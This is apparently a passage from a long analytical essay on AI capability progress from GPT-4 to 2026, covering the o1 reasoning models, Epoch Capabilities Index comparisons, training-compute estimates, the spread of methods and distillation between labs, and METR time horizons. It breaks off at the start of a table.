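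A score on this benchmark depends on both the model and its "scaffold", the software that lets the model search files, run code and try again. GPT-4's results on an easier selection of SWE-bench tasks ranged from 2.7% to 28.3% depending on the scaffold. OpenAI got 33.2% from GPT-4o with the best of several public scaffolds, and DeepSeek later got 38.8% from the same version. The near-tie between GPT-4o and the June version of Sonnet is therefore weak evidence of which was better at fixing software.

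Anthropic's tests of its own models are easier to interpret. Claude 3 Opus solved 22.2% of the tasks, the June Sonnet 33.4% and the October Sonnet 49.0%. The original GPT-4 has no score, but Opus was level with it on the index, so it is a reasonable substitute. The June Sonnet's lead over Opus is about four standard errors and the October Sonnet's is about nine. On a separate coding test that Anthropic built in-house, the three models scored 38%, 64% and 78%.

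The benchmark has since fallen out of favor. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports an audit of 138 tasks that its o3 model often failed, which found serious flaws in 59% of them. OpenAI also found that the leading models could recite parts of the original fixes, which are public, and it stopped reporting scores. The best score at that point was 80.9%.

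Models in 2024 may also have memorized some fixes, but memorization poorly explains Sonnet's jump from 33.4% to 49.0%, because Anthropic lists the same knowledge cutoff, April 2024, for both versions.

### How the o1 models work

On 12 September 2024, OpenAI released o1-preview and a smaller model, o1-mini. These were the first reasoning models, which companies train by reinforcement learning to work through a long chain of steps before answering. Older chat models could also reason step by step when asked, but they had learned to do so mostly from human text, while OpenAI trained o1 to do it well.

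Reinforcement learning needs a reward, and a computer can hand one out automatically when a mathematics problem has a known answer or a programming task comes with tests. OpenAI did not disclose which problems it used for o1, but problems with checkable answers are the natural choice. In the simplest version, the model reads a problem x and writes a chain of reasoning c and an answer a. Training adjusts the model's parameters θ to maximize the average reward:

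$$J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{x}\;\mathbb{E}_{(c,a)\sim \pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x)}\big[\,r(x,a)\,\big]$$

Here π is the model's probability of writing a particular chain and answer, and r is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. The reward depends only on the answer, so nobody has to write or grade the reasoning. If the model attempts a problem 16 times and succeeds twice, training makes the two successful chains more likely, along with whatever habits they contain. According to OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024), this is how o1 learned to correct its own mistakes, split hard steps into easier ones and drop an approach that wasn't working.

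If all 16 attempts fail, every reward is zero and the model learns nothing from them. The method therefore needs a pretrained model that already succeeds some of the time.

OpenAI also found that o1's accuracy rose as it used more computation while answering. The company plotted computation on a logarithmic scale, so each further gain requires multiplying the computation instead of adding a fixed amount.

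### OpenAI's comparison of GPT-4o and o1

For its main comparison, OpenAI used the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a 15-question exam that helps select the US mathematics olympiad team. It also gave results for the full o1 model, which it had not yet released:

| Test | GPT-4o | o1-preview | o1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME, one answer per problem | 9.3% | 44.6% | 74.4% |
| AIME, most common of 64 answers | 13.4% | 56.7% | 83.3% |
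| GPQA Diamond, one answer | 50.6% | 73.3% | 77.3% |
| – physics questions | 59.5% | 89.4% | 92.8% |
| – chemistry questions | 40.2% | 59.9% | 64.7% |
| – biology questions | 61.6% | 65.9% | 69.2% |
| Codeforces rating | 808 | 1,258 | 1,673 |

The announcement's main text lists GPT-4o's AIME score as 12% instead of 9.3%, but the difference is minor compared with o1's 74%. The gap between the two models is more than four standard errors, even for a single 15-question exam. When a trained scoring program chose among 1,000 answers per problem, o1 reached 93%.

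Anthropic left o1 out of its October tables on the grounds that a model that computes for so long before responding is hard to compare with ordinary ones. The difference in computation is a fair objection, but OpenAI's second row shows that extra computation alone was not enough. Taking the most common of 64 answers raised GPT-4o's score by only four points, to a level still 61 points below o1's score with a single answer. A majority vote helps only if the model already tends towards the right answer, and GPT-4o rarely did on these problems. GPT-4o was not unusually weak among ordinary models, since the October version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 16.0%.

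One of OpenAI's comparisons looks inflated. In its o1 announcement, OpenAI gave GPT-4o's score on MATH as 60.3%, but it had reported 76.6% when it launched GPT-4o. o1's score of 94.8% was a gain of either 34.5 or 18.2 points, depending on which figure is right.

The improvement was also uneven. On GPQA Diamond, o1 gained 33 points in physics, where many questions need a long calculation, but only 8 in biology. On SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions, o1-preview scored 42.4%, barely above GPT-4o's 39.0%. Human raters preferred o1-preview by a wide margin for mathematics, coding and data analysis, but not for some language tasks. These results fit Marcus's expectation that such models would be far better at some things and only slightly better at others.

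Still, the change was large for people who worked on those things. Experts with doctorates, recruited by OpenAI to answer the GPQA Diamond questions, scored just under 70%, according to a news report excerpted in Human Progress' *In awe scientists impressed by latest ChatGPT model o1*. In the same report, the chemist Andrew White says observers had been disappointed by how little chatbots had improved at scientific tasks in the year and a half since GPT-4, until o1. Timothy Lee, who had suspected the previous winter that the standard design was nearing its limits, found it surprisingly hard to invent puzzles that o1 couldn't solve. In Understanding AI's *OpenAI just unleashed an alien of extraordinary ability*, he called o1 "head and shoulders above every other LLM on the market".

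### The first intervals wholly above GPT-4's

On the index, o1-preview scores 135.8 (132.2 to 139.3) and o1-mini scores 136.6 (133.0 to 138.0). These two models, released eighteen months after GPT-4, are the first whose entire intervals lie above GPT-4's, which ends at 130.1.

No model before o1-preview had led GPT-4 by so much on so many unrelated tests. o1-preview's GPQA Diamond score is 34 points above GPT-4's, about seven standard errors. On Codeforces, where OpenAI allowed both models ten attempts per problem, o1-preview was rated 1,258 and the original GPT-4 was rated 392. o1-preview was also far ahead on the Connections puzzles.

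Requiring separate intervals is a strict test, because it assumes bad luck twice over. Two intervals overlap if the newer model could be as weak as its lower end and the older one as strong as its upper end, but both are unlikely to be true at once. If the two errors are independent, with standard errors s₁ and s₂, two 90% intervals separate only when the lead exceeds

$$1.645\,(s_1 + s_2)$$

while the standard error of the lead itself is only

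$$\sqrt{s_1^2 + s_2^2}$$

When s₁ and s₂ are equal, the lead must be about 2.3 standard errors for the intervals not to overlap. Chance alone would produce a lead that large in about one in a hundred comparisons, not one in twenty.

A less strict test compares the lead with the combined uncertainty. It takes the distance w₁ from GPT-4's score to its upper end and the distance w₂ from the newer score to its lower end, and requires a lead of more than √(w₁² + w₂²):

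| Model | Lead over GPT-4 | Lead required | Separate intervals? |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o (May 2024) | 2.6 | 6.0 | No |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (June) | 3.81 | 3.87 | No |
| o1-preview (12 September) | 9.6 | 5.3 | Yes |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro (24 September) | 6.5 | 5.7 | No |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (October) | 8.1 | 5.9 | No, by 0.2 points |

The September Gemini and the October Sonnet pass this version of the test, and their GPQA scores support the result, so both very probably surpassed GPT-4. The June Sonnet misses by a few hundredths of a point, which is too little to rule it out. o1-preview and o1-mini come first on the index under either test.

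Many users, especially programmers, nevertheless date the change to Claude 3.5 Sonnet, with good reason. The June model was much better at repairing code, and it replied without a long wait. According to Anthropic's launch post, *Claude 3.5 Sonnet*, it was free on the company's website, and its paid price matched that of its mid-range predecessor. The Decoder's *Anthropic launches Claude 3.5, potentially the most capable AI model yet* shows that some observers saw it as a possible new leader from the first day. OpenAI at first offered o1-preview only in ChatGPT and to selected developers, and Anthropic's *Introducing computer use, a new Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and Claude 3.5 Haiku* (2024) reports that the October Sonnet beat o1-preview on SWE-bench Verified.

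That October release of Sonnet could also operate a computer by looking at screenshots and issuing clicks and keystrokes, a skill GPT-4 had never had. It completed 14.9% of the tasks on OSWorld, a test of everyday computer use. This was nearly twice the next-best system's 7.8% but far below the 72% that people completed.

### Other companies adopt the method

OpenAI replaced o1-preview with the full o1 in ChatGPT on 5 December 2024. The version it released to developers on 17 December scored 142.7 on the index. On 20 December, OpenAI announced o1's successor, o3, but the public could not use it until April 2025. For those four months, outsiders had to take its scores largely on trust, as they had with Gemini Ultra. The released version of o3 scored 82.8% on GPQA Diamond in OpenAI's table and 147.1 on the index.

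By early 2025, OpenAI's rivals were also releasing reasoning models. DeepSeek released R1, an open-weight model, on 20 January. It scores 139.7 (137.3 to 140.8), three points below o1 but four above o1-preview, which OpenAI had released four months earlier. By comparison, rivals had needed about a year to match GPT-4. Google released a version of Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking (136.2) a day after R1, and Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet (141.8) on 24 February.

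Comparing R1 with DeepSeek-V3 also gives a rough idea of how much reasoning training adds. DeepSeek built both from the same pretrained model, and R1 scores 6.6 points higher. The true effect is probably larger, because some of V3's post-training data came from an early version of R1.

### GPT-4.5 and the return on scale

OpenAI released GPT-4.5, previously known as Orion, on 27 February 2025. It was the closest thing to a public test of scale without the new reasoning method. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI trained it with 3.8 × 10²⁶ FLOP, about 18 times as much as GPT-4. It scores 137.6 (134.9 to 139.4), above every earlier non-reasoning model and five points below o1.

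OpenAI's table shows where the extra scale helped:

| Test | GPT-4o (May 2024) | GPT-4.5 | o1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 87.2% | 90.8% | 91.8% |
| GPQA Diamond | 49.9% | 69.5% | 75.7% |
| MATH (a 500-problem sample for the newer two) | 76.6% | 87.1% | 96.4% |
| SimpleQA | 39.0% | 62.5% | 42.6% |

On one reading, scaling had worked. GPT-4.5's index score is 11.4 points above GPT-4's, and their intervals do not overlap. On GPQA Diamond it came within about six points of o1, not much more than sampling error, without any training in long reasoning. Its factual knowledge was much broader than o1's, and this was the area that reasoning training had improved least. The expected gain was also smaller than the one from GPT-3 to GPT-4. With the exponent of −0.05 used earlier, 18 times the compute removes about 13% of the avoidable error, compared with 19% for that earlier step.

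The other reading is that increasing scale had become an inefficient way to improve capability. Developers had learned a great deal in the two years between GPT-4 and GPT-4.5. DeepSeek-V3 scored 6.9 points above GPT-4 with about a sixth of its compute, so better methods could account for more than half of GPT-4.5's gain over GPT-4. GPT-4.5 used roughly 115 times as much compute as V3 and scored only 4.5 points higher. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released three days before GPT-4.5, scored four points higher than GPT-4.5 with less than a tenth of the compute, by Epoch AI's estimates.

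GPT-4.5's coding results also support the employee's doubts about Orion's coding ability. It scored 88.6% on HumanEval, compared with 91.0% for GPT-4o, although both scores are too close to the maximum for the comparison to be very informative.

GPT-4.5 is good evidence against the claim that larger models had stopped improving, and its factual knowledge is hard to explain without its size. It is equally good evidence that a company with a fixed budget in early 2025 would have gained more on most benchmarks by training a smaller model to reason. Sutskever's remark that results from pretraining had plateaued was too strong, but the people at OpenAI who had hoped for another GPT-4-sized jump from scale alone did not get one.

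## Why rival labs arrived at similar capability

Other companies took about a year to match GPT-4. Epoch AI dates the end of its lead to 29 February 2024, 352 days after its release. Between March and August 2024, new flagship models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and Mistral AI all scored between 126.5 and 130.0 on the Epoch Capabilities Index. These scores were at most four points above that of the original GPT-4, which had scored 13 points higher than GPT-3.5 Turbo.

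The companies may have had similar amounts of compute, known the same methods or trained their models on the same text, including GPT-4's answers. They may have preferred cheaper models to better ones, or the training method may have reached a limit. Several of these explanations could be true at once, but they lead to different predictions.

### Similar compute

If training compute determines capability, rival labs should have fallen short of GPT-4 when they used less compute, matched it when they used about as much, and clearly passed it only when they used far more. Patel and Nishball (2024) made this argument in *100,000 H100 Clusters*, written for SemiAnalysis, a chip industry research firm. They agreed that capabilities had generally stagnated since GPT-4, but argued that this was only because nobody had been able to put far more compute into a single model.

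The compute figures below are Epoch AI's estimates, and the index scores come from its September 2026 data. The figures for Inflection-2 and Gemini Ultra come from an older Epoch AI list, which labels estimates as high or low precision.

| Model | Release | Training compute (FLOP) | Multiple of GPT-4's | Confidence | ECI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (original) | March 2023 | 2.1 × 10²⁵ | 1 | Likely | 126.2 |
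| Llama 2-70B | July 2023 | 8.1 × 10²³ | 0.04 | Confident | 113.6 |
| Claude 2 | July 2023 | 3.9 × 10²⁴ | 0.2 | Speculative | 119.5 |
| Falcon 180B | September 2023 | 3.8 × 10²⁴ | 0.2 | Confident | 111.7 |
| Inflection-2 | November 2023 | 1.0 × 10²⁵ | 0.5 | High precision | – |
| Gemini 1.0 Ultra | December 2023 | 5.0 × 10²⁵ | 2.4 | Low precision | – |
| Mistral Large | February 2024 | 1.1 × 10²⁵ | 0.5 | Likely | 121.0 |
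| Llama 3.1-405B | July 2024 | 3.8 × 10²⁵ | 1.8 | Confident | 129.0 |
| Mistral Large 2 | July 2024 | 2.1 × 10²⁵ | 1 | Likely | 127.5 |
| Grok-2 | August 2024 | 3.0 × 10²⁵ | 1.4 | Confident | 130.8 (December version) |
| Grok 3 | February 2025 | 3.5 × 10²⁶ | 17 | Likely | 139.1 |
| GPT-4.5 | February 2025 | 3.8 × 10²⁶ | 18 | Likely | 137.6 |

Scores in the table broadly rose with compute. No rival used as much compute as GPT-4 until Gemini Ultra, nine months after GPT-4. The models from 2024 with one to two times GPT-4's compute scored one to five points above it, and the two with more than ten times as much scored at least 11 points above it. Compute was not the only factor, since Falcon 180B used almost five times as much as Llama 2-70B and scored slightly lower.

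Meta's Llama models give a rough idea of how much compute is worth, because models of the same generation share most of their data and methods. From the smallest to the largest model, the index score rose by about 12 points per tenfold increase in compute in the first generation, 15 in Llama 2 and 9 in Llama 3.1. The last step in Llama 3.1, from 70 to 405 billion parameters, brought only about 5 points per tenfold increase. The expected difference between a model with compute C and GPT-4 is therefore roughly

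$$\Delta \approx k \log_{10}\frac{C}{C_{\text{GPT-4}}}, \qquad k \approx 5 \text{ to } 15$$

Gemini Ultra would gain only two to six points from using 2.4 times as much compute as GPT-4, which is less than the width of GPT-4's interval. Companies whose compute budgets differed by a factor of two would therefore have reached similar capability without copying one another.

However, the compute estimates for some of the most important models cannot be used to test this explanation, because they are based on it. Epoch AI had no training details for Claude 3 Opus, GPT-4o or Gemini 1.5 Pro, so it inferred their compute from their benchmark scores. When it tried this method on models whose compute was known, the average error was a factor of 2.2, and the estimate for DeepSeek-V2 was 4.6 times too high. It also based its estimates for Gemini Ultra and Mistral Large 2 partly on benchmark scores.

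Llama 3.1-405B and Grok-2 are better evidence. Epoch AI calculated Llama's compute from the model's size and data, and Grok-2's from xAI's hardware, training time and statements.

### Why nobody trained a much larger model sooner

The training compute of notable models has grown four- to fivefold per year since 2010, according to *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025). At a growth factor g per year, a tenfold increase takes

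$$t = \frac{\ln 10}{\ln g}$$

years, or 17 to 20 months. A model with ten times GPT-4's compute was therefore due between August and November 2024. Grok 3 arrived in February 2025, 23 months after GPT-4, and was the first model in Epoch AI's data above 10²⁶ FLOP.

Grok 3 used 17 times GPT-4's compute, and an increase of that size should take 21 to 24 months, which accounts for the apparent delay of a few months. Epoch AI's earlier estimate of Grok 3's compute was even higher, at 4.6 × 10²⁶ FLOP. The largest training runs were therefore roughly on the long-term trend by early 2025, and most of the wait was the normal time between one very large model and the next.

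A chip shortage made it hard for labs to progress faster. After ChatGPT's release, demand for Nvidia's H100 far exceeded supply. The main bottleneck was the packaging step that joins the processor to its fast memory, for which the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC had limited capacity. In September 2023, TSMC's chairman, Mark Liu, expected the packaging shortage to last about 18 months, until roughly March 2025.

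Meta's training run for Llama 3.1-405B shows how many chips a tenfold increase would have required. Its 16,384 H100s each performed about 400 trillion operations per second. At that speed, ten times GPT-4's compute would have taken

$$\frac{2.1 \times 10^{26}}{16{,}384 \times 4 \times 10^{14}} \approx 3.2 \times 10^{7} \text{ seconds}$$

or just over a year. Finishing in 100 days would have required about 61,000 chips.

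Companies also needed buildings to house their chips. In June 2024, Patel and Nishball reported that OpenAI and Microsoft, xAI and Meta were racing to build clusters of more than 100,000 chips. The servers for one such cluster cost over $4 billion, and the cluster needed about 150 megawatts of power, five times as much as the largest US national-laboratory supercomputer. No single data-center building had that much capacity available for a new cluster. xAI was converting an old factory in Memphis, where it later trained Grok 3.

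Larger clusters also failed more often. Even if each network link lasted five years on average, a cluster with 100,000 links would have its first failure after about 26 minutes. Each restart from a saved copy could lose more than 200 chip-days of work. Patel and Nishball estimated that a working cluster of this size would provide about 6 × 10²⁶ FLOP in 100 days, almost 30 times GPT-4's compute.

These obstacles explain why no company made a tenfold jump in 2023, but not why nobody released a model with five times GPT-4's compute in the first half of 2024. Such a model would have needed about 30,000 chips for 100 days. OpenAI, at least, seems to have had other plans for its chips.

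### DeepSeek-V3 as a hard case

DeepSeek-V3 is the clearest problem for the compute explanation. It used 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, about a sixth of GPT-4's compute, and Epoch AI rates the FLOP estimate as "Confident". By the formula above, V3 should have scored 4 to 12 points below GPT-4, but it scored almost seven points above.

Better methods can account for much of the difference. Ho and colleagues estimated that the compute needed for a given performance halves about every eight months. Over the 21 months between GPT-4 and DeepSeek-V3, that comes to a factor of

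$$2^{21.4/8} \approx 6.4$$

so a typical developer in December 2024 would have needed about 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP to match GPT-4. That is almost exactly what DeepSeek used. The close agreement is partly luck, since the range around the eight-month figure is wide, but it means V3's low compute was not in itself extraordinary. V3 was unusual in how far it passed GPT-4.

It wasn't alone, either. Qwen2.5-72B passed GPT-4 with a little over a third of its compute, and Phi-4 with less than a twentieth.

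Once better methods are taken into account, Llama 3.1-405B scored lower than expected. It had 1.8 times GPT-4's compute, and 16 months of progress in methods was worth another factor of four. Together these should have put it 4 to 13 points above GPT-4, but it was only 2.8 points ahead. Patel and Nishball thought that Gemini Ultra, Llama 3.1-405B and Nvidia's Nemotron-4 340B all had at least as much compute as GPT-4 but wasted it on inferior architectures.

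That is plausible for Llama, which used all its parameters for every token. But if differences in design can explain any model that did better or worse than its compute implies, the compute explanation can fit almost any result. It needs a separate account of which labs knew how to use compute well.

### How knowledge spread

Much of the basic recipe was public. OpenAI's 2020 paper on scaling laws and DeepMind's 2022 Chinchilla study described how to divide a compute budget between parameters and text. Meta used the same approach to choose the size of Llama 3.1-405B.

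People also took unpublished knowledge with them when they changed jobs. Dario Amodei, who co-wrote OpenAI's paper, co-founded Anthropic. Arthur Mensch, who co-wrote the Chinchilla study, co-founded Mistral AI. xAI's founding team included former employees of OpenAI, DeepMind and Google.

Details of GPT-4 leaked in mid-2023, including the reported 1.8 trillion parameters and a training time of 90 to 100 days. Patel and Nishball report about 20,000 of Nvidia's older A100 chips, while the Transformer newsletter article *Where have the really big AI models gone?* gives about 25,000. To reach 2.15 × 10²⁵ FLOP, the chips would have needed to run at about 42% of their maximum speed if there were 20,000 of them, or 34% if there were 25,000. Both speeds are realistic, so the leak is at least internally consistent. Epoch AI's estimate also uses the hardware and training time, probably from the same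 leak, so its agreement with SemiAnalysis is weak confirmation.

The leak was probably more useful for planning a budget than for building the model. Rivals learned roughly how much compute would be enough, but not how OpenAI had prepared its data or kept training stable. Half a year later, Willison still thought the rest of the field did not know how to build GPT-4.

Knowledge does not appear to have spread mainly through staff who left the leading labs. The best evidence is DeepSeek, which did well apparently by relying on published research and its own experiments. Its founder, Liang Wenfeng, said in 2024 that nobody on the team behind DeepSeek-V2 had returned from overseas. Conversely, two of Inflection AI's three founders had worked at DeepMind, yet by the company's own figures its best model fell slightly short of GPT-4.

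### Shared text and training on GPT-4's answers

All these companies trained on large collections of web text, and by 2024 some used similar amounts. Llama 3.1-405B, DeepSeek-V3 and Qwen2.5-72B each trained on 15 to 18 trillion tokens, and their index scores are within about four points of one another, even though Llama used almost 12 times as much compute as V3. But Llama 3-8B also trained on about 15 trillion tokens and scored only 116.3, so a similar amount of text did not guarantee similar capability.

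Some developers also trained on OpenAI's models' answers. OpenAI's terms forbade customers from using the answers to develop competing models, but there are several documented cases:

- In spring 2023, researchers at several universities made Vicuna by fine-tuning Meta's LLaMA-13B on about 70,000 conversations that ChatGPT users had shared online.
- Microsoft, OpenAI's partner, openly used GPT-4 to generate training text for its small Phi models.
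- In December 2023, xAI's Grok turned down a request by citing OpenAI's policies. Igor Babuschkin, an engineer at xAI, explained that the web was full of ChatGPT's answers and that the company had picked some up by accident.
- In January 2025, OpenAI said it had seen evidence that DeepSeek had distilled its models, but it did not publish the evidence at the time.

The benefit of such training varied widely. In Epoch AI's September 2026 data, Vicuna scores 93.9, six points below the unmodified LLaMA-13B at 99.9. The intervals overlap, so Vicuna may not have been worse, but the conversations evidently did not add much general capability. Microsoft had far better results with Phi-3-mini, which was released in April 2024 and scores 117.0 with about the same training compute as LLaMA-13B. Models also improved in other ways during the 14 months between the two releases, and text that resembles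 exam questions may raise benchmark scores more than practical ability.

Model-generated text explains how some small models became so good better than it explains why the largest companies reached the same level. If copying GPT-4 had been the main reason for convergence, the copies should have scored no higher than GPT-4, but Phi-4 scored almost five points higher. There is also little evidence of copying in the first models to catch up. According to Epoch AI, Amodei said that Anthropic had not used a larger or more expensive model in any way to train Claude 3.5 Sonnet. His statement contradicts Erdil's guess that Anthropic had distilled it from such a model, but does not rule out the use of text from models of similar or smaller size.

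### Companies that did not catch up

The convergence looks more remarkable if we count only the companies that succeeded. By the end of 2024, eight companies besides OpenAI had a model that scored above the original GPT-4's 126.2: Anthropic, Google, Meta, Mistral AI, xAI, Microsoft, Alibaba and DeepSeek. The same data include models released since early 2023 by at least twelve other developers, none of which reached GPT-4's score.

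Most of the twelve built small or specialized models and were not trying to match GPT-4. The more relevant failures are those of well-funded developers:

- The Technology Innovation Institute had government money, but its Falcon 180B scored below GPT-3.5 Turbo.
- Amazon, one of the largest buyers of AI chips, released Nova Pro in December 2024. It scored 123.9 (111.1 to 126.6), so it probably fell short of GPT-4, which was by then 21 months old.
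- Inflection AI raised $1.3 billion in June 2023 and announced a planned cluster of 22,000 H100s. At Meta's training speed, that many chips could have supplied more than three times GPT-4's compute in 100 days. Less than a year later, Microsoft had hired away most of the company's staff.

The Chinese start-up 01.AI is harder to classify. Its Yi-34B scored 117.0, but the index has no score for its later Yi-Lightning.

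Money and published research did not guarantee a GPT-4-level model, which counts against the simplest versions of the explanations based on compute and on shared knowledge. Still, most companies that made a sustained attempt succeeded.

The available data also omit some failures. A company has little reason to release an expensive model that is worse than what its rivals sell, and Anthropic never released Claude 3.5 Opus. Epoch AI found candidates for its list of models above 10²⁵ FLOP partly by looking for high benchmark scores, so the list could omit a poor model that a little-known developer trained with that much compute.

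### Cheaper models instead of larger ones

OpenAI had more compute after GPT-4 but, according to Patel and Nishball, used most of it for smaller models that were cheaper to run, such as GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-4o. They wrote in June 2024 that OpenAI had only recently begun training its next tier of model. Between March 2023 and mid-2024, the prices of OpenAI's models fell quickly while their scores barely rose, as would be expected if companies were choosing lower costs over higher capability.

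This explains OpenAI's behavior better than that of its rivals. A company without ChatGPT's huge user base had much to gain from a model clearly better than GPT-4. Anthropic and Google wanted to claim first place and advertised every small lead they had. They probably stayed near GPT-4's level in early 2024 because they could not yet do much better. OpenAI's choice still mattered for everyone, because OpenAI might have raised the standard its rivals were trying to meet but left it almost unchanged.

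The same trade-off persisted even after larger models became possible. Josh You of Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI had about 500,000 GPUs at the start of 2025, according to Transformer. A training run of 10²⁷ FLOP, which would have continued the earlier growth between GPT models, would have occupied about half of them for three months. OpenAI also needed those chips to serve customers and run experiments. It instead trained GPT-5 with an estimated 6.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP, about a sixth of GPT-4.5's compute, though Epoch AI labels that estimate "Speculative". GPT-5 still scored 12 points higher than GPT-4.5.

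### A ceiling of the method or of the tests

The convergence did not mark a ceiling for non-reasoning models, which kept improving with much more compute. Grok 3 scored 13 index points above the original GPT-4, and GPT-4.5 scored 11 points above it. Epoch AI estimates that non-reasoning models improve by six points per year, compared with 14 points per year at the frontier since the first reasoning models.

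GPT-4.5's results better support the weaker claim that making chat models larger had become a less efficient use of compute than training them to reason.

If instead the tests were too easy to separate the models, models that scored alike on old benchmarks should have differed on harder ones, and many did. For example, the models that DeepSeek compared in December 2024 were almost level on MMLU but far apart at fixing real software bugs. Easy benchmarks exaggerated the convergence but did not create it, because the flagship models of mid-2024 were also close together on the index, which includes harder tests.

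### Weighing the explanations

Compute best explains why rivals took a year to match GPT-4. They needed time to obtain chips and finish a training run of that size, and the models they released in the meantime used much less compute. Compute also explains much of the similarity between models in mid-2024, since training budgets within a factor of about two of each other should produce models that score only a few points apart. OpenAI's decision to work on cheaper models also made it easier for rivals to catch up.

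But similar compute can't be the whole reason that companies stayed close together, because they still did so after their compute had diverged. Three models from early 2025 make this clear:

| Model | Training compute (FLOP) | ECI |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 3.5 × 10²⁴ | 139.7 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 3.3 × 10²⁵ | 141.8 |
| Grok 3 | 3.5 × 10²⁶ | 139.1 |

R1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Grok 3 scored within three points of one another, although Claude 3.7 Sonnet used about ten times as much compute as R1, and Grok 3 used about ten times as much as Claude 3.7 Sonnet. R1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet could reason at length before answering, while the Grok 3 score is for the version without that ability. A company that adopted a better method could therefore make up for a hundredfold disadvantage in compute, as DeepSeek did with R1 within months of o1-preview's release.

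The spread of methods is therefore the more general explanation for why so many companies reached the same level. It is also the hardest to measure, because nobody can quantify what a new employee remembers or what a company learned from a competitor's product. Training on answers copied from other models probably mattered most for small models. Later results most directly contradict the explanation that the method had reached a ceiling. It remains uncertain how much compute contributed relative to knowledge, because OpenAI, Google and Anthropic have not published the training compute of their models from this period.

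## How the period looks with the data of 2025 and 2026

People who debated in 2024 whether progress had plateaued could not know how unusual GPT-4's long lead would turn out to be, or how much progress would speed up afterwards. Both are fairly clear from later data, though estimates of the speed-up depend on how it is measured.

### GPT-4's lead and the leaders that followed

GPT-4 held first place on the Epoch Capabilities Index for 352 days. Epoch AI counted 17 models that held first place after it, up to June 2026, with a median lead of about seven weeks. The longest of these leads were o1's (98 days), o1-mini's (96) and Claude 3.5 Sonnet's (84).

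Epoch AI dates Claude 3 Opus by its snapshot, 29 February 2024. If the count runs to Anthropic's announcement of the model on 4 March instead, GPT-4 led for 356 days. More importantly, Epoch AI treats any increase in the top score as a change of leader. Opus led GPT-4 by only 0.3 points, and recalculating the index can reverse a lead that small. For example, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Pro was 0.3 points ahead of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 in the data used for the count, but Fable 5 was 0.8 points ahead in the September 2026 data.

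Under a stricter rule, a model would become the new leader only if its entire 90% interval were above the old leader's interval. This rule reduces the number of changes of leader in the September 2026 data from 17 to six. GPT-4's lead grows to 548 days, ending with o1-mini in September 2024, and the next five leads last between 96 and 120 days. GPT-4's lead is therefore exceptionally long under either rule, but many of the seven-week leads ended with the new leader practically tied with the old one.

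The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year* offers two reasonable interpretations of the count: rivals needed a long time to match GPT-4, and competition has since become much fiercer. Although the leads were short, the 17 changes together raised the best score by 36 points, so progress was not slow.

### Three estimates of the speed-up

The best score rose by 3.8 points in the 15 months from GPT-4 to Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and by 20 points in the next 14 months, to GPT-5. In points per year, that is

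$$\frac{3.8}{1.27} \approx 3.0 \qquad\text{and then}\qquad \frac{20}{1.13} \approx 17.7$$

Epoch AI fixed the 20 points when it chose those two models as anchors, so only the ratio between the two gains is informative. That ratio depends on GPT-4's score, which is uncertain. If GPT-4's true score is at the bottom of its interval, the first gain was 9.2 points, or 7.3 per year, and the later rate was 2.4 times as high instead of almost six times.

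Epoch AI's three trend studies use more models and find a smaller but still large speed-up:

| Study | Data | Method | Earlier rate | Later rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | Leading models since December 2021 | Two lines that meet at the best-fitting date | 8.3 points per year | 15.5 points per year |
| April 2026 | The index and three other measures | Eight kinds of curve, tested by how well they predict later models | – | Two to three times the earlier rate |
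| September 2026 | Leading models since GPT-4 | Separate lines for non-reasoning and reasoning models | 6 points per year | 14 points per year |

In the first study, Epoch AI placed the change on 8 April 2024. The date is uncertain, with a 90% interval from March 2023 to August 2024. The intervals for the two rates, 6 to 11 and 13 to 18 points per year, do not overlap.

The earlier rates differ mainly because the studies' data start at different times. The December study includes the rapid improvement before GPT-4. In its data, the best score rose from 109 in December 2021 to 126 when GPT-4 came out. The September study starts with GPT-4, so its line begins with a year in which the best score hardly changed.

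The two studies also use lines of different shapes. In the September study, the line for reasoning models starts 4.7 points above the other line on 12 September 2024, the day OpenAI released o1-preview and o1-mini. The December study's two lines have to meet, so they can account for such a jump only by bending earlier and rising more steeply. This probably helps explain why that study found a break five months before the first reasoning models and a slightly higher rate after it. A dating problem may also have contributed. The December data list a single Gemini 1.5 Pro, dated May 2024, with a score of 132.3, but in the September data the May version scores 127.2 and only the September 2024 version reaches 132.7.

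Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (April 2026) compared the curves by fitting each one to the early data, predicting the following six months, and repeating this as more models were added. Separate lines for reasoning and non-reasoning models predicted best on three of the four measures: the index, METR's time horizons and a set of mathematics benchmarks. Several other accelerating curves did almost as well, so the study is stronger evidence for a speed-up than for any exact rate.

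Reasoning models are probably not the whole explanation. The best score among non-reasoning models rose by only 0.3 points from GPT-4 to Opus, then by 11 points over the next year, from Opus to GPT-4.5. A single trend line of 6 points per year hides that difference. Chat models were already improving faster in 2024, although some, such as DeepSeek-V3, were trained partly on a reasoning model's output.

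### METR's time horizons

METR's measure has a more concrete unit than the index. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) introduced it to compare models as different as GPT-2 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. METR pays skilled professionals to complete tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and averages the times of those who succeed. For some tasks it relies on experts' estimates instead. It then runs each model on the same tasks and fits a curve to its results:

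$$P(\text{success}) = \frac{1}{1 + (t/h)^{\beta}}$$

Here t is the time a person needs for the task, β determines how quickly the chance of success falls as tasks get longer, and h is the model's time horizon, the value of t at which the model has a 50% chance of success. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* stresses that h measures a task's difficulty, not how long the model works on it. Models are usually several times faster than people on tasks they can complete.

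In January 2026, METR enlarged the test from 170 to 228 tasks and re-estimated some of the models. The results in minutes are:

| Model | Original test | Revised test |
|---|---|---|
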